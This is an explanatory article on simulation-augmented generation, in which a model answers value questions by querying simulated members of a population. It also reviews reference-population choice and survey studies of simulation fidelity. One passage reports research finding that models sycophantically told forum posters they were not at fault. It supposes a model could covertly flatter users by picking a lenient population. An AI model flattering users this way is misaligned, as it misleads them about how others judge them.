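# Simulation-augmented generation: answering questions about what one ought to do with simulated members of a population

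## What simulation-augmented generation is and where it came from

Simulation-augmented generation (SAGE) is a proposed way for an AI model to answer questions about what someone ought to do or think. While producing its reply, the model puts the question to simulations of individual people instead of giving its own view. It merges their answers and tells the user whose views went into the result. Smitha Milli and nine co-authors proposed the method in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (2026). *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026), by an overlapping group, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, works out one of the method's steps mathematically. Six of that paper's nine authors list FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, as an affiliation.

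Such a reply is appealing because it is meant to represent real people, but whether it does depends on every step of the procedure. A single prompt is enough to illustrate those steps.

### The steps, on one prompt

Kraiczy and colleagues use the prompt "Should we have mandatory national military service?" The word "we" doesn't specify who is meant, so the model first picks a reference population, the set of real people whose views the answer should represent. For this prompt, the population of the user's country is a natural choice. Milli and colleagues would also let the user adjust it, for example to ask for the views of people young enough to be conscripted.

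A country has too many inhabitants to simulate each one, so the system keeps a simulation pool, usually a sample of the population. Kraiczy and colleagues take 1,000 as a typical size. Querying all 1,000 for one chat reply would take too long, cost too much money, and leave too little room for the rest of the conversation in the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). So for each prompt, the system selects a small slate of simulated persons, perhaps ten, and queries only those. This step is called routing. The selection depends on the prompt because the ten who best span opinion on conscription may be the wrong ten for a question about inheritance.

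The selected simulations then say in their own words which considerations matter most, rather than voting for or against. One might bring up defence preparedness, and another might point to what young people give up when they spend a year in uniform. In the synthesis step, the model combines these answers into one reply that reflects the range of views, and it discloses whom it consulted and how representative the synthesis is. In an invented example, the model might write that six of ten simulated residents put the readiness of the armed forces first, three thought young people would give up too much, one objected to compulsion as such, and the ten came from a pool of 1,000 adults matched to the census.

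### How a language model can answer as a particular person

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word in a text is. It writes by picking a probable word, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. It is trained on an enormous body of writing by adjusting the program until its probabilities fit what actually comes next. All sorts of people produced that writing, and what comes next depends partly on who is speaking. For example, the model will predict different sentences about conscription after the opening of a retired officer's memoirs than after the opening of a Quaker schoolteacher's diary. This makes it possible to create a simulated person, which is a language model set up, by a description in the prompt or by further training, to answer as one particular individual would.

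The simplest method, demographic prompting, describes a person only by attributes such as age, sex, party and income, but people with the same attributes can disagree. Kraiczy and colleagues use richer material in two ways. Their political simulations represent 310 Americans who discussed the 2024 campus protests on Remesh, an online platform where participants write down their views and vote on each other's. The prompt for each simulation contains seven demographic attributes, the participant's written views, and the participant's votes on other people's statements. The simulations use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, without further training.

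For personal advice, they use "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The simulator here is HumanLM, which Shirley Wu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model produces attempts, each attempt is scored, and high-scoring attempts become more likely. An attempt scores higher when it matches things such as the stance and emotion behind what the real user wrote. The prompt includes a summary of that user's history on the site.

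The fidelity of a simulated person is how closely its answers match those of the real one. The Remesh case shows why fidelity is hard to measure. The dialogue contained four questions. Kraiczy and colleagues generated 1,000 further prompts for training and testing, but no participant answered these prompts. A simulated answer to a new question is therefore a prediction of what a person would say, and for nearly every prompt a user might type, there is no real answer to compare it with.

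### Normative questions and the argument for a mirror

A normative question, such as "Should we have conscription?", asks what someone ought to do or think rather than what is the case. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher whose earlier proposal is discussed below, offers a usable test: a question involves values if reasonable people with access to the same information could still strongly disagree about it. Mathematics problems and plain factual questions, such as "How many countries have conscription?", normally don't meet this test. Many real prompts mix normative and factual questions. A decent answer about military service needs some facts about what conscription costs and whether it produces useful soldiers, and simulated citizens are a poor source for those facts.

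Milli and colleagues start from the growing use of AI systems for guidance of this kind. Models can shape what users believe and decide in many ways users cannot see. Where a question has no ground truth, meaning no correct answer to check a reply against, they argue that the main failure is steering the user toward a conclusion and leaving the user less able to form one. They conclude that the model should act as a faithful mirror of society and show the user the range of opinion in it, without ruling on the question.

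Someone who thinks that at least some moral questions have right answers, which people find by argument and not by counting opinions, will reject the condition about ground truth for those questions. They may also regard a faithful report of a mistaken majority's view as a bad answer. A separate dispute is whether knowing what others think helps a person who asked what to do.

Even if a reader accepts the argument, a SAGE reply can still be wrong. "Should we have military service?" may have no right answer, but a SAGE reply is meant to answer a different question, "What do adults in this country consider important about military service?", which does have one. This is both a point in the proposal's favour and a burden on it, because researchers can test a claim about what people think.

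### How it differs from preference training and from retrieval

The usual way to shape how a model replies is preference training. Raters choose the better of two replies, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices as a score, and further training makes the language model more likely to give replies that score well. In the simplest version, a single score combines all the raters' choices. If 60 per cent of raters prefer a reply that leans toward conscription and 40 per cent prefer one that leans against, the first reply gets the higher score, and with enough training the model will give it to everybody. This settles the raters' disagreement once, before the public uses the model, and nothing in the reply shows users that 40 per cent of raters preferred the other one.

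Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, also objects that prevailing methods target a fixed set of preferences and so risk locking in today's values while society's norms change. Her method, like SAGE, works at the time of answering. A jury of reward models, fitted to different people's preferences, votes on several candidate replies to select one. SAGE doesn't have to choose one view, because its synthesis can include several.

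The name "simulation-augmented generation" echoes retrieval-augmented generation, a common technique in which a system searches a collection of documents and places the relevant passages in the model's context window before the model writes. Simulation-augmented generation works in much the same way, but with simulated persons in place of documents. This changes how the evidence can be checked. A retrieved passage existed before the query, so a reader can open the document and see whether the quotation is accurate. Because a simulated answer is created in response to the query, the only way to check it is to ask a real person.

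### Three kinds of pluralism

Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend, and pluralistic alignment attempts to do so when people want different things. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three things a pluralistic model might do. Suppose 60 per cent of a country favours mandatory service, 36 per cent opposes it because of the cost or the loss of liberty, and 4 per cent are pacifists who reject all armies.

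A model with Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable opinion, sets out all the reasonable positions in a single reply. It includes the pacifist position if that position is reasonable, however few people hold it. A model with steerable pluralism can adopt one perspective on request, such as a pacifist's, and keep to it. Distributional pluralism concerns the pattern of answers across many attempts. If someone asks such a model the question a hundred times in separate conversations, about 60 answers will favour service, 36 will oppose it on grounds of cost or liberty, and four will be pacifist.

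Kraiczy and colleagues place SAGE nearest to Overton pluralism, and it does produce a single reply that covers a range of views. But it also draws on the other two kinds of pluralism. Users can steer it by changing the reference population. It also takes the distribution of views into account, because Kraiczy and colleagues set proportional representation as the criterion for routing, which means that a like-minded group should get about the same share of the slate as it has of the population.

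These aims can conflict. On a slate of ten, proportionality guarantees a place only to groups that make up at least a tenth of the population, so the pacifists, at 4 per cent, have no claim to one. A reply built from that slate may omit their position, which an Overton reply would have to include. A slate of 25 would guarantee them a place. Kraiczy and colleagues leave the size of the slate to whoever builds the application. That is reasonable for a mathematical paper, but it means that a setting most users will never see determines which minorities a reply must mention. Overton pluralism has a difficulty too, because somebody must decide which views count as reasonable. Proportional selection largely replaces that judgement with a count of how many people hold each view.

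### Leike's simulated citizen panels

The idea of simulating citizens so that a model can handle questions of value predates SAGE. Jan Leike published "A proposal for importing society's values" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, on 9 March 2023. He worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, but presented the idea as his own and not as company policy. He objected that technology companies were settling value questions for everyone, mostly unilaterally. For instance, OpenAI's employees wrote the content policy that determined what its models would say, and they often disagreed about the details.

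Leike based his proposal on deliberative democracy, in which a small, randomly selected group of citizens (a "minipublic") studies an issue, debates it and reaches a decision. He proposed to imitate this in four steps. Developers first collect questions of value that come up in real chatbot use. They then pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on those questions, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record the deliberations. Next they train a language model to reproduce each participant's contributions given a description of that participant. When a new question arrives, copies of the model, each given a different background, debate it, and some aggregation rule turns the debate into an answer.

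The description would be one or two pages about the experiences and convictions that had shaped the person's opinions. Leike thought demographic data was a poor substitute because views vary so much within any demographic group.

Leike proposed simulating deliberation because convening real people is too slow and expensive for the millions of small value questions an AI system raises. A reasonably representative minipublic costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months. He estimated that the GPT-3.5 model available at the time produced text about 200 times more cheaply than the fastest typist on the US minimum wage, so a dollar would buy a simulated debate that might take people dozens of hours. He imagined a button beside each ChatGPT reply that a user could press to contest it. A simulated panel would then decide whether the reply had been appropriate. The user could read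 the debate or join it, and if the panel disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers.

Like Leike's proposal, SAGE uses a set of simulated individuals who respond when they are needed. Leike's panel deliberates and decides how an AI system should behave toward everyone, whereas SAGE gathers individual judgements for one user who has asked a question and leaves the decision to that user. The designs are similar, but it is harder to show that one descends from the other, because the precursor that Kraiczy and colleagues name is Modular Pluralism (2024), which consults a fixed set of models representing different communities. Leike pointed to earlier DeepMind work by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, as a first step in the direction of his proposal.

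Leike acknowledged that most people would never take part and that the process would rest on technology few of them understand. If a decision turned out badly, people could read the transcripts but would have nobody to hold responsible. The results would depend heavily on the choice of aggregation rule. He also noted that pretrained models carry harmful stereotypes and that it was technically hard to simulate people changing their minds during a long discussion. He insisted that the panels should be an inexpensive approximation to democratic institutions and should not replace them. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) goes further, arguing that language models cannot serve some democratic functions even in principle.

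*Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises two more objections. The first is that the scheme would tie the whole future to the opinions of a dozen ordinary people from 2025. This has some force against a panel whose verdicts govern what powerful AI systems do, but much less against a report that users can ignore. The second is that a company might handpick the jury to get the results it wants. This applies almost equally to SAGE, because somebody has to set the default population and build the pool.

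Of the ways to evaluate the trained model, Leike thought that comparing its verdicts with those of real minipublics came closest to measuring what matters, but was also the most expensive. He added that continued checks of this kind work only if the backgrounds given to the model belong to real people who could do the deliberating themselves. Yet he also counted it as an advantage that the method could simulate members of groups that are too small to recruit from or have no members at all. These aims conflict, because a simulation that corresponds to no real person cannot be checked against anyone's verdict, so there can be no such evidence for trusting it. SAGE simulates individuals from a stated population, so its simulations can at least be tested.

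### Where error can enter

Even perfectly accurate simulations will represent the wrong group if the model takes "we" to mean the country when the user meant a town, or if the pool underrepresents people who never go online.

An individual simulation may be inaccurate, giving a person views that the person does not hold. The simulations may also be inaccurate as a group, for example by varying less than the people they represent. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) treats matching the diversity of the population as a central requirement. A pool can get the average opinion on conscription right and still lack this diversity if its members all express similar, moderate views. That would be a serious failure for SAGE, which is supposed to give the user the range of views.

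Routing adds its own error. To avoid querying the entire pool, the method that Kraiczy and colleagues test uses a low-compute predictor to guess roughly where each simulated person's answer would fall, then chooses the slate from those guesses. Developers can check the guesses by running every simulation and comparing the answers, but this doesn't measure how closely the simulations match the people they represent. The paper's experiments therefore test how well a slate represents the pool, and take the pool's answers as given.

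Kraiczy and colleagues leave synthesis to future work. A model that merges ten answers into three paragraphs can omit the only dissenting view, describe a six-to-four split as what "most people feel", or soften an objection until its author would not recognise it. Later steps also can't reliably correct the mistakes of earlier ones, because a view missing from the pool will not reach the slate, and the synthesis draws only on the slate.

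Finally, users may misread the reply. They may take a report of opinion for advice, or treat the majority's view as the answer. A user who learns that the model "consulted" ten residents may also assume that ten real people were asked, when the residents were simulated. Kraiczy and colleagues write that a trustworthy system still needs other components, including high-fidelity simulation, suitable interfaces and estimates of confidence, and they caution against deploying their routing method without them.

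## Choosing and building the reference population

Before a system can ask simulated citizens about conscription, someone has to decide whose views the reply should represent and assemble a pool of simulated people to stand for them. Deciding whose views count is a political judgement that more data won't settle. Assembling the pool is mostly survey methodology, though using a language model to fill gaps in the data introduces some new kinds of error.

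### The candidates

The user's country is the obvious population for the question about military service, since a conscription law would apply there, but other choices are reasonable. The young adults whom the army would call up have the most at stake. Former conscripts and serving officers have experience that most voters lack. A user who belongs to a pacifist church may want to know what its other members think. Someone who believes that moral questions have the same answer everywhere may want the views of people in general, including those in a neighbouring country who would live across the border from the larger army.

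The obvious choice of population also depends on the prompt. If a user asks about a family quarrel over a wedding, a national sample seems a poor choice when the family comes from another country and follows its customs. Someone deciding whether to continue a painful treatment may care only about the views of people who have been through it.

### The boundary problem

Democratic theorists call a harder version of this question the boundary problem, and they have argued about it for decades. People who disagree about who may vote can't settle the matter by voting, because they would first have to agree on who may take part in that vote. *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) traces the name to a 1983 article by Frederick Whelan and gives Northern Ireland as a practical example. Voters in Northern Ireland, in the whole of Ireland and in the whole United Kingdom might reach three different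 verdicts on a peace treaty, and a vote within any one of these electorates couldn't show that it was the right one to ask.

A natural answer is to give a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects, but this would include nearly everyone on nearly every question. The political philosopher Robert Goodin explains why in his 2007 paper "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives". Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes, so the principle is circular if it covers only the people actually affected. Goodin avoids the circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which makes the principle useless for defining one country's electorate.

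*Defining the demos* (2012) replies that the affected-interests approach misunderstands democracy. Democratic procedures express the agency of a people, and not everyone with interests is an agent. A newborn, for example, has an interest in defence policy but cannot help decide it. On this account, theorists should worry less about who makes a decision and more about what any group may permissibly do to outsiders. Boudou, in *In Defense of the All-Affected Principle*, keeps the principle but denies that it requires a single worldwide electorate. He would use it to judge how people take part in cross-border matters and who represents them.

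Laura Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), compares three rival rules, which give a say in a decision to people affected by it, people subjected to it, or people who share national, social or cultural ties. She concludes that neither of the two leading rules, affectedness and subjection, fits every case. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, thinks that theorists have focused too narrowly on who belongs to the deciding body, and that they should settle this together with where its decisions apply and which issues are on its agenda.

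Most of this dispute concerns the right to take part in a decision. A SAGE reply is not a decision, so the problem is milder for SAGE than for a parliament. A reply can also report two populations side by side, such as all adults and those young enough to serve, and describe both accurately, whereas a vote needs one electorate. Miller's advice applies fairly well to SAGE, because the population and the question can change together. It makes sense to ask the whole country whether the law is fair, and to ask people of call-up age what they would give up by spending a year in uniform.

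Some of the difficulty remains because a chat reply is short, so somebody must choose which population it leads with. If millions of people read replies built on the same choice, it may affect what they take to be normal opinion. Goodin (2010) observes in *Global democracy* that countries extended the vote to everyone late in their democratic development, after they had limited arbitrary rule and found ways to hold the sovereign to account. By analogy, a company could publish which populations its model uses, and let outsiders examine the pattern of choices, long before anyone agrees on which populations are right.

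### All adults, or those who would serve

The choice of reference population can determine whether a simulation finds majority support. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of a country's adults are young enough to be called up, and that 30 per cent of them favour conscription, compared with 65 per cent of older adults. Support among all adults is then 0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 65 = 61.5 per cent, even though 70 per cent of those liable to serve do not favour it.

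The national figure also depends little on what the young think. It would fall only to 58.5 per cent if all of them opposed conscription, and rise only to 68.5 per cent if all of them supported it. A user who learns that about six in ten adults favour service therefore learns almost nothing about the views of the people who would have to serve.

SAGE collects considerations in people's own words, so a small group can contribute something that the percentages hide, but only if it gets onto the slate. A tenth of this country is of call-up age, so ten people drawn at random would include nobody of that age about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). Proportional routing does better only to the extent that young adults agree with one another, because it guarantees places only to like-minded groups. For this prompt, a reply that reports the two populations separately seems clearly better than one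 that reports either alone.

### Defaults chosen by the model

Although users can adjust the population, most will probably never touch the setting, so the model's default matters more.

A model that chooses the default population is making the kind of value judgement that SAGE was supposed to keep it from making. For example, it could answer a question about eating meat by simulating people from the user's country or people who have thought hard about animal welfare, and be fairly sure in advance which way each group would lean. There is also some reason to expect models to favour the user when they choose. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 models on posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole?" in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51 per cent of these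 cases. The experiment concerned direct replies, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a model with this tendency could flatter users less visibly by choosing a lenient population, even if it followed every later step of the procedure faithfully.

One way to limit this discretion is to have a human operator choose the panel and state its make-up openly. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues built a system of this kind, jury learning, in 2022. It is meant for tasks such as deciding whether an online comment is toxic, where the people who label the training examples disagree and ordinary training favours the majority's label. The system learns to predict the label each annotator would give. The operator then specifies a jury, for instance one with a higher proportion of women and Black jurors than the annotator pool, because these groups are often harassed. The system draws annotators who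 fit the specification, predicts each one's verdict and combines the predictions. In a field evaluation, practitioners put together diverse juries that changed 14 per cent of the classifications.

That figure is a fair indication of how much the choice of jury matters, since only the jury's composition changed, not the comments or the annotators' predicted labels. In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) credit jury learning with making value choices transparent, but object that it aggregates judgments statistically, which doesn't guarantee a logically consistent or normatively sound result. Jury learning has a further limit for SAGE, because an operator can write down a jury for one well-defined task, such as moderating a forum, but a chatbot receives prompts on every subject. The operator would have to write general rules for choosing populations and leave the model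 to apply them.

Munir and colleagues propose a more radical approach, which weights people by how well they reason. A language model, GPT-5.1, scores each forum comment from 1 to 5 on several qualities. For claims of fact, a comment's weight is the sum of its scores for justification and deliberation, multiplied by its score for freedom from bias. Weights range from 2 to 50, so one excellent comment can count as much as 25 poor ones. The resulting verdicts differed from the forum's own on 62 per cent of 600 posts chosen for being controversial. Human evaluators agreed with the system 86 per cent of the time, so the verdicts are not arbitrary. But GPT-5.1 decides how much each comment counts, so a user who wanted to know what people think would get the views of people whose arguments it rates highly.

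### Populations chosen by the user

Letting users change the population partly addresses the worry about defaults, since a tenant in a dispute with a landlord can ask what tenants think. But users can also try different populations until one agrees with them, and then quote only that one. Even if every reply is accurate, selecting among them this way is misleading, just as it is when a researcher tests twenty hypotheses and publishes only the one that worked.

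The interface could make this harder by asking for the population before it shows any answer, and by always showing the result for a standard population next to the result for the chosen one. Neither measure would stop a determined user, but the second would at least show the tenant that most other people see the dispute differently. Users can also have honest reasons to change the population, such as wanting to hear from people who have faced the same choice, so banning changes would do more harm than good.

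The user's own community is a particularly tempting reference population, but it is also particularly hard to represent. The people who answer on the forum "Am I the Asshole?", for example, are self-selected. Munir and colleagues report that after 18 hours a program adopts the judgement in the most upvoted comment as the forum's verdict. Later arguments have no effect, and because of time zones, North American readers may judge a family quarrel in an Asian setting. "What the community thinks" could therefore mean the view of all its members, of those who comment, of those who vote, or of those who happened to be online at the time. Designers who offer a community as a reference population have to specify which of these they mean.

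### From a population to a pool

After someone chooses a population, the system needs simulated members of it. Kraiczy and colleagues assume that this pool corresponds to a random, possibly stratified, sample of the real people. Their proof that a small pool can represent a large population relies on the simplest case, in which every possible sample of a given size is equally likely, though real samples never quite meet this condition.

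A survey draws its respondents from a list called the sampling frame, and nobody outside the frame can enter the pool. An electoral roll leaves out foreign residents, and a panel recruited on the internet leaves out people who are never online. Within the frame, stratified sampling ensures that the right number of people from each group enters the sample. The surveyor divides the frame into groups, such as age bands within regions, and samples each one separately.

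Weighting corrects some of the imbalance that remains. If people under 30 make up 20 per cent of adults but only 10 per cent of respondents, each of their answers gets a weight of 2 (20 ÷ 10), and each answer from an older person gets a weight of 0.89 (80 ÷ 90). This works if the young people who responded resemble the young people who didn't. Suppose that young people who answer surveys follow the news and mostly favour conscription, while those who ignore surveys mostly oppose it. Weighting would match the sample to the census on age but still overstate young people's support for conscription.

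The same reasoning applies to any pool that a company describes as "matched to the census", because the match covers only the attributes that the census records. Such a pool can have exactly the right ages, incomes and regions and still contain no pacifists. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compares model-generated answers with the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs, and warns against treating demographic categories as a full account of a population's attitudes.

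People who never answer surveys are the hardest to simulate reliably. A language model will produce an answer for anybody it can describe. Since surveyors know little about these people's opinions, the model has to infer them from people with similar recorded characteristics. Its answers may be accurate, but the survey cannot be used to check them.

Small groups raise a more tractable problem. A group that makes up one in a thousand of the population has a 37 per cent chance of having no members in a random pool of 1,000. Surveyors deal with this by oversampling, which means recruiting, say, 50 members of the group and scaling down the weight of each. A simulation pool could do the same, but the developers would also have to scale down those members' budgets. The routing rule of Kraiczy and colleagues gives every person in the pool the same starting budget for buying places on the slate,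 so 50 members of a tiny group would otherwise claim far more than their share. A later section covers the mathematical question of how many people a pool needs in general.

### Drawing people from demographic tables

All of this requires real respondents, who are expensive and may not consent to being simulated. Several methods instead create fictional people from published statistics.

Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, used the simplest method. They took eight attributes from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, and whether the person discusses politics with family and friends. For each invented respondent, they drew each attribute separately, with every value as likely as it was common among the 5,441 real respondents. GPT-3.5-turbo then received the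 eight values as a first-person description and answered the survey question. One set of 5,441 answers cost 70 cents and took an hour.

This worked well on the 2020 presidential vote. Among the real respondents, 58.88 per cent chose Biden. Ten simulated samples of made-up people averaged 57.43 per cent and varied little. That was closer than the 55.61 per cent from a comparison sample in which each simulated person had the actual attributes of one real respondent.

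That result is suspicious, because drawing attributes separately removes the correlations between them. If 40 per cent of a sample are Republicans and 30 per cent are liberals, separate draws will make 12 per cent of the pool liberal Republicans, many times more than exist. Such a pool can produce the right total only if the errors cancel or if most of the attributes hardly matter. The breakdown by party suggests that the simulated votes depended mostly on party. When Sun and colleagues simulated each party's supporters separately, 99.96 per cent of the Democrats voted for Biden and 99.22 per cent of the Republicans for Trump, which is more extreme than the real figures. The simulation was least accurate for independents, for whom party gives little guidance.

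The method mostly failed on questions where party affiliation predicted answers less well. Of ten other survey questions, only the one on income inequality produced simulated answers that were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones. About 90 per cent of the simulated sample said that growing racial diversity made the country a better place to live, including 87 per cent of simulated white people and 98 per cent of simulated Black people. Among real respondents, the shares were about 54 per cent of white people and 55 per cent of Black people.

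For same-sex marriage, the method got the order of the groups wrong. Real approval was 70.43 per cent among white respondents and 57.08 per cent among Black respondents, but simulated approval was 77.46 and 95.67 per cent, respectively. A SAGE reply built on this pool would have wrongly described Black Americans as the more approving group. Sun and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's training to avoid harmful statements pushed it toward inoffensive answers, and more strongly for some groups than for others. The model dates from 2023, so the size of these errors is weak evidence about current systems. The next section covers the accuracy of simulated answers more generally. The weakness in the sampling method doesn't depend on the model, because a table of separate percentages doesn't show which combinations of attributes occur in real people.

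*Justice After Identity* (2026) describes a related failure in the simulation itself. A model given several identities may collapse them into the most salient one and imitate cultural shorthand, so that a simulated Black, conservative, churchgoing veteran answers as a generic member of one of those categories. As a remedy, the paper proposes giving the same moral dilemmas to a diverse set of real respondents and to models with matching identities, then comparing the answers.

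### Fitting the population to the topic

A fixed pool representing a whole country may suit a question about conscription but be wrong for one about skateboarding. *HAG* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the population to the topic. A language model first picks the demographic attributes that matter for the topic and ranks them by importance. It then estimates shares for one attribute at a time, each conditional on the ones before. For example, it might estimate what proportion of the relevant people are young, then what proportion of those young people are women. Multiplying these shares gives the target proportion for each combination of attributes. If 40 per cent are young and 30 per cent of those are women, young women should make up 12 per cent of the pool.

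This conditional structure keeps the connections that random silicon sampling loses. For each branch, HAG also draws matching real respondents from the World Values Survey, and uses a language model to invent new ones only if the survey has too few.

To test HAG, Chen and colleagues needed the true demographics of people interested in a topic. They collected posts from Bluesky, product reviews from Amazon and film reviews from IMDB, and compared HAG's populations with the people who wrote the posts and reviews. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between the generated and reference populations that is zero when their demographic shares are identical. The figures for methods that use a language model are averages over four models.

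| Method | Bluesky | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.510 |
| Asking a language model for a population directly | 0.539 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| HAG | 0.345 | 0.414 | 0.393 |

HAG does best in all three, but it beats the direct request by 36 per cent for Bluesky and only 8 per cent for Amazon. On a second distance measure, it does worse than the direct request for film reviews. These scores also compare one attribute at a time, so they don't test whether the tree gets combinations of attributes right, which is its purpose.

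A more serious problem is that a language model inferred the "true" demographics from the text of the posts, which carried no record of their writers' age or income. Chen and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found 92 per cent consistency, but a person can't reliably tell a reviewer's age from a film review either. The benchmark therefore measures how well one model's estimate of an audience agrees with another model's estimates of its individual members. If both models rely on the same stereotypes about who reviews power tools, they can agree even when both are wrong.

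HAG estimates who takes part in discussion of a topic, so even with perfect data it would not answer the question SAGE is meant to answer. Its estimate is the right target for marketing or for simulating a social network. For conscription, it would favour people who post about conscription and leave out an eighteen-year-old who would have to serve but never writes about politics. Someone still has to decide whether people who discuss a topic should count for more than those who don't, and a benchmark of this kind cannot settle that.

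### Detail that the model writes

An obvious way to flesh out an invented person with eight attributes is to have a language model add a job, some hobbies and a few convictions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested whether this helps. They generated about a million personas with six openly available models, at four levels of detail. The simplest personas had only age, sex, race and state, which the researchers drew from census tables that give these attributes in combination. At the second level, a model added facts such as income and occupation, chosen from fixed categories. At the third, it added subjective traits such as political affiliation and leisure preferences, in its own words. At the most detailed level, the model wrote a free description of the person.

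Li and colleagues found that adding more model-written detail to personas made election simulations less accurate. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered for them, the least detailed personas came closest to the real result of the 2024 presidential election. Each added layer of detail moved the simulated electorate to the left, and with the most detailed personas every state voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted left, even though the models had probably seen those results in training. The bias persisted when each model answered for personas that other models had written.

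The drift extended beyond elections to everyday choices. As personas became more detailed, they increasingly preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheap one without such features, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no real answers to these questions, so the results show the direction of the drift but not whether the answers were wrong. They did compare simulated answers with real ones on 500 questions from Pew surveys of Americans. The match again varied with the type of persona, much more on some topics than on others.

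The descriptions partly explain this result. An analysis found that they became more positive and more subjective as the models wrote more. It seems likely that a model asked to describe a 58-year-old man from Alabama in detail tends to write an agreeable character, and that the simulation then takes its opinions from that character. The census attributes stay correct, so checking the pool's demographics would not reveal the problem.

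Automatic quality checks may not catch this either. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a system for trying out behavioural experiments on simulated participants, turns a stated demography into 50 personas. It checks whether each persona is coherent with the demographics and whether it is redundant with the others, then keeps the pool for later runs. This is sensible for finding flaws in a study plan, but it would introduce errors if the pool were meant to represent a population. Real people are often incoherent, and a representative pool should contain many near-duplicates wherever many people are alike. Removing them makes rare types look more common than they are.

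Li and colleagues' result counts against detail that a model invents, but not against detail that comes from real people, such as the statements and votes that Kraiczy and colleagues took from participants in the campus-protest dialogue. A developer who wants richer simulated persons therefore has to ask real people more questions, which takes the time and money that simulation was meant to save.

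## Survey studies: simulated and real answers compared across groups

Whether a developer needs to pay for those extra interviews depends on how closely simulated answers already match real ones, and existing surveys are the cheapest way to measure that. Researchers take a survey that real people have answered, describe the respondents to a language model, and have it answer the same multiple-choice questions. They compare the shares of real and simulated respondents who chose each option, overall and within groups such as women or Catholics.

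### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Suppose a survey asks whether the country should have mandatory military service. Among real respondents, 50 per cent say yes, 30 per cent say no and 20 per cent don't know. Among simulated ones, the shares are 60, 35 and 5 per cent. The gaps are 10, 5 and 15 percentage points, which add up to 30. The total variation distance (TVD) is half of that sum, or 0.15:

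TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

Pₖ is the share of real respondents who chose option k, and Qₖ is the share of simulated respondents who did. Halving the sum avoids double counting, since each misplaced answer makes one option's share too large and another's too small. A TVD of 0.15 means that 15 of every 100 simulated answers would have to move to another option to match the real result. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

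TVD ignores the order of the options. On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", it treats an answer that is off by one step the same as one that is off by four. For such scales researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps each misplaced answer has to move. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the previous section used for demographic shares, can also compare answers.

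The distance between simulated and real answers is hard to judge on its own. Two random samples of real people will differ a little by chance, so no simulation can be expected to reach exactly zero. A simulation is useful only if it beats a guess that needs no language model, such as assuming that every group answers like the country as a whole. Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from the choice of that guess.

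### What a matching average can hide

Early studies often compared averages, which can match even when the distributions of answers are very different. On a five-point scale, for example, 40 per cent of real people might choose 1, 20 per cent 3 and 40 per cent 5, while in the simulation 10 per cent choose 2, 80 per cent choose 3 and 10 per cent choose 4. Both averages are 3, but the TVD is 0.80. A SAGE reply based on this simulation would describe a sharply divided country as mostly indifferent.

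A simulation can match the spread of answers to every question and still get the relations between questions wrong. Suppose half of a country's adults favour conscription, half favour higher taxes, and the two opinions are unrelated, so a quarter favour both. A simulation in which the same half favours both policies has a TVD of zero on each question. But its share of people who favour both is twice the real share, and nobody in it favours only one.

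Errors can also cancel across groups, so a simulation may get the national total right while overestimating support among older people and underestimating it among younger ones.

### Silicon samples and the first doubts

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, coined the term "silicon sample" for a simulated group of survey respondents. They used GPT-3, an early large language model, to simulate each participant in a human study. Each simulated subject got a first-person demographic backstory and completed the same tasks as the real participant. Argyle and colleagues argued that such a model contains many biases, each belonging to some group of people, and that the right backstory can bring out the bias of a given group. They called this property algorithmic fidelity, set out four criteria for it, and reported that GPT-3 met them in studies of American politics. They suggested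 that researchers could use silicon samples to explore hypotheses before spending money on human subjects.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) were more sceptical in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They built a test set called OpinionQA from American public opinion polls and compared language models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups, on topics from abortion to automation. The models matched some groups much better than others. The groups they matched poorly included widowed people and people aged 65 and over. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group, as demographic prompting does, did not remove the mismatch.

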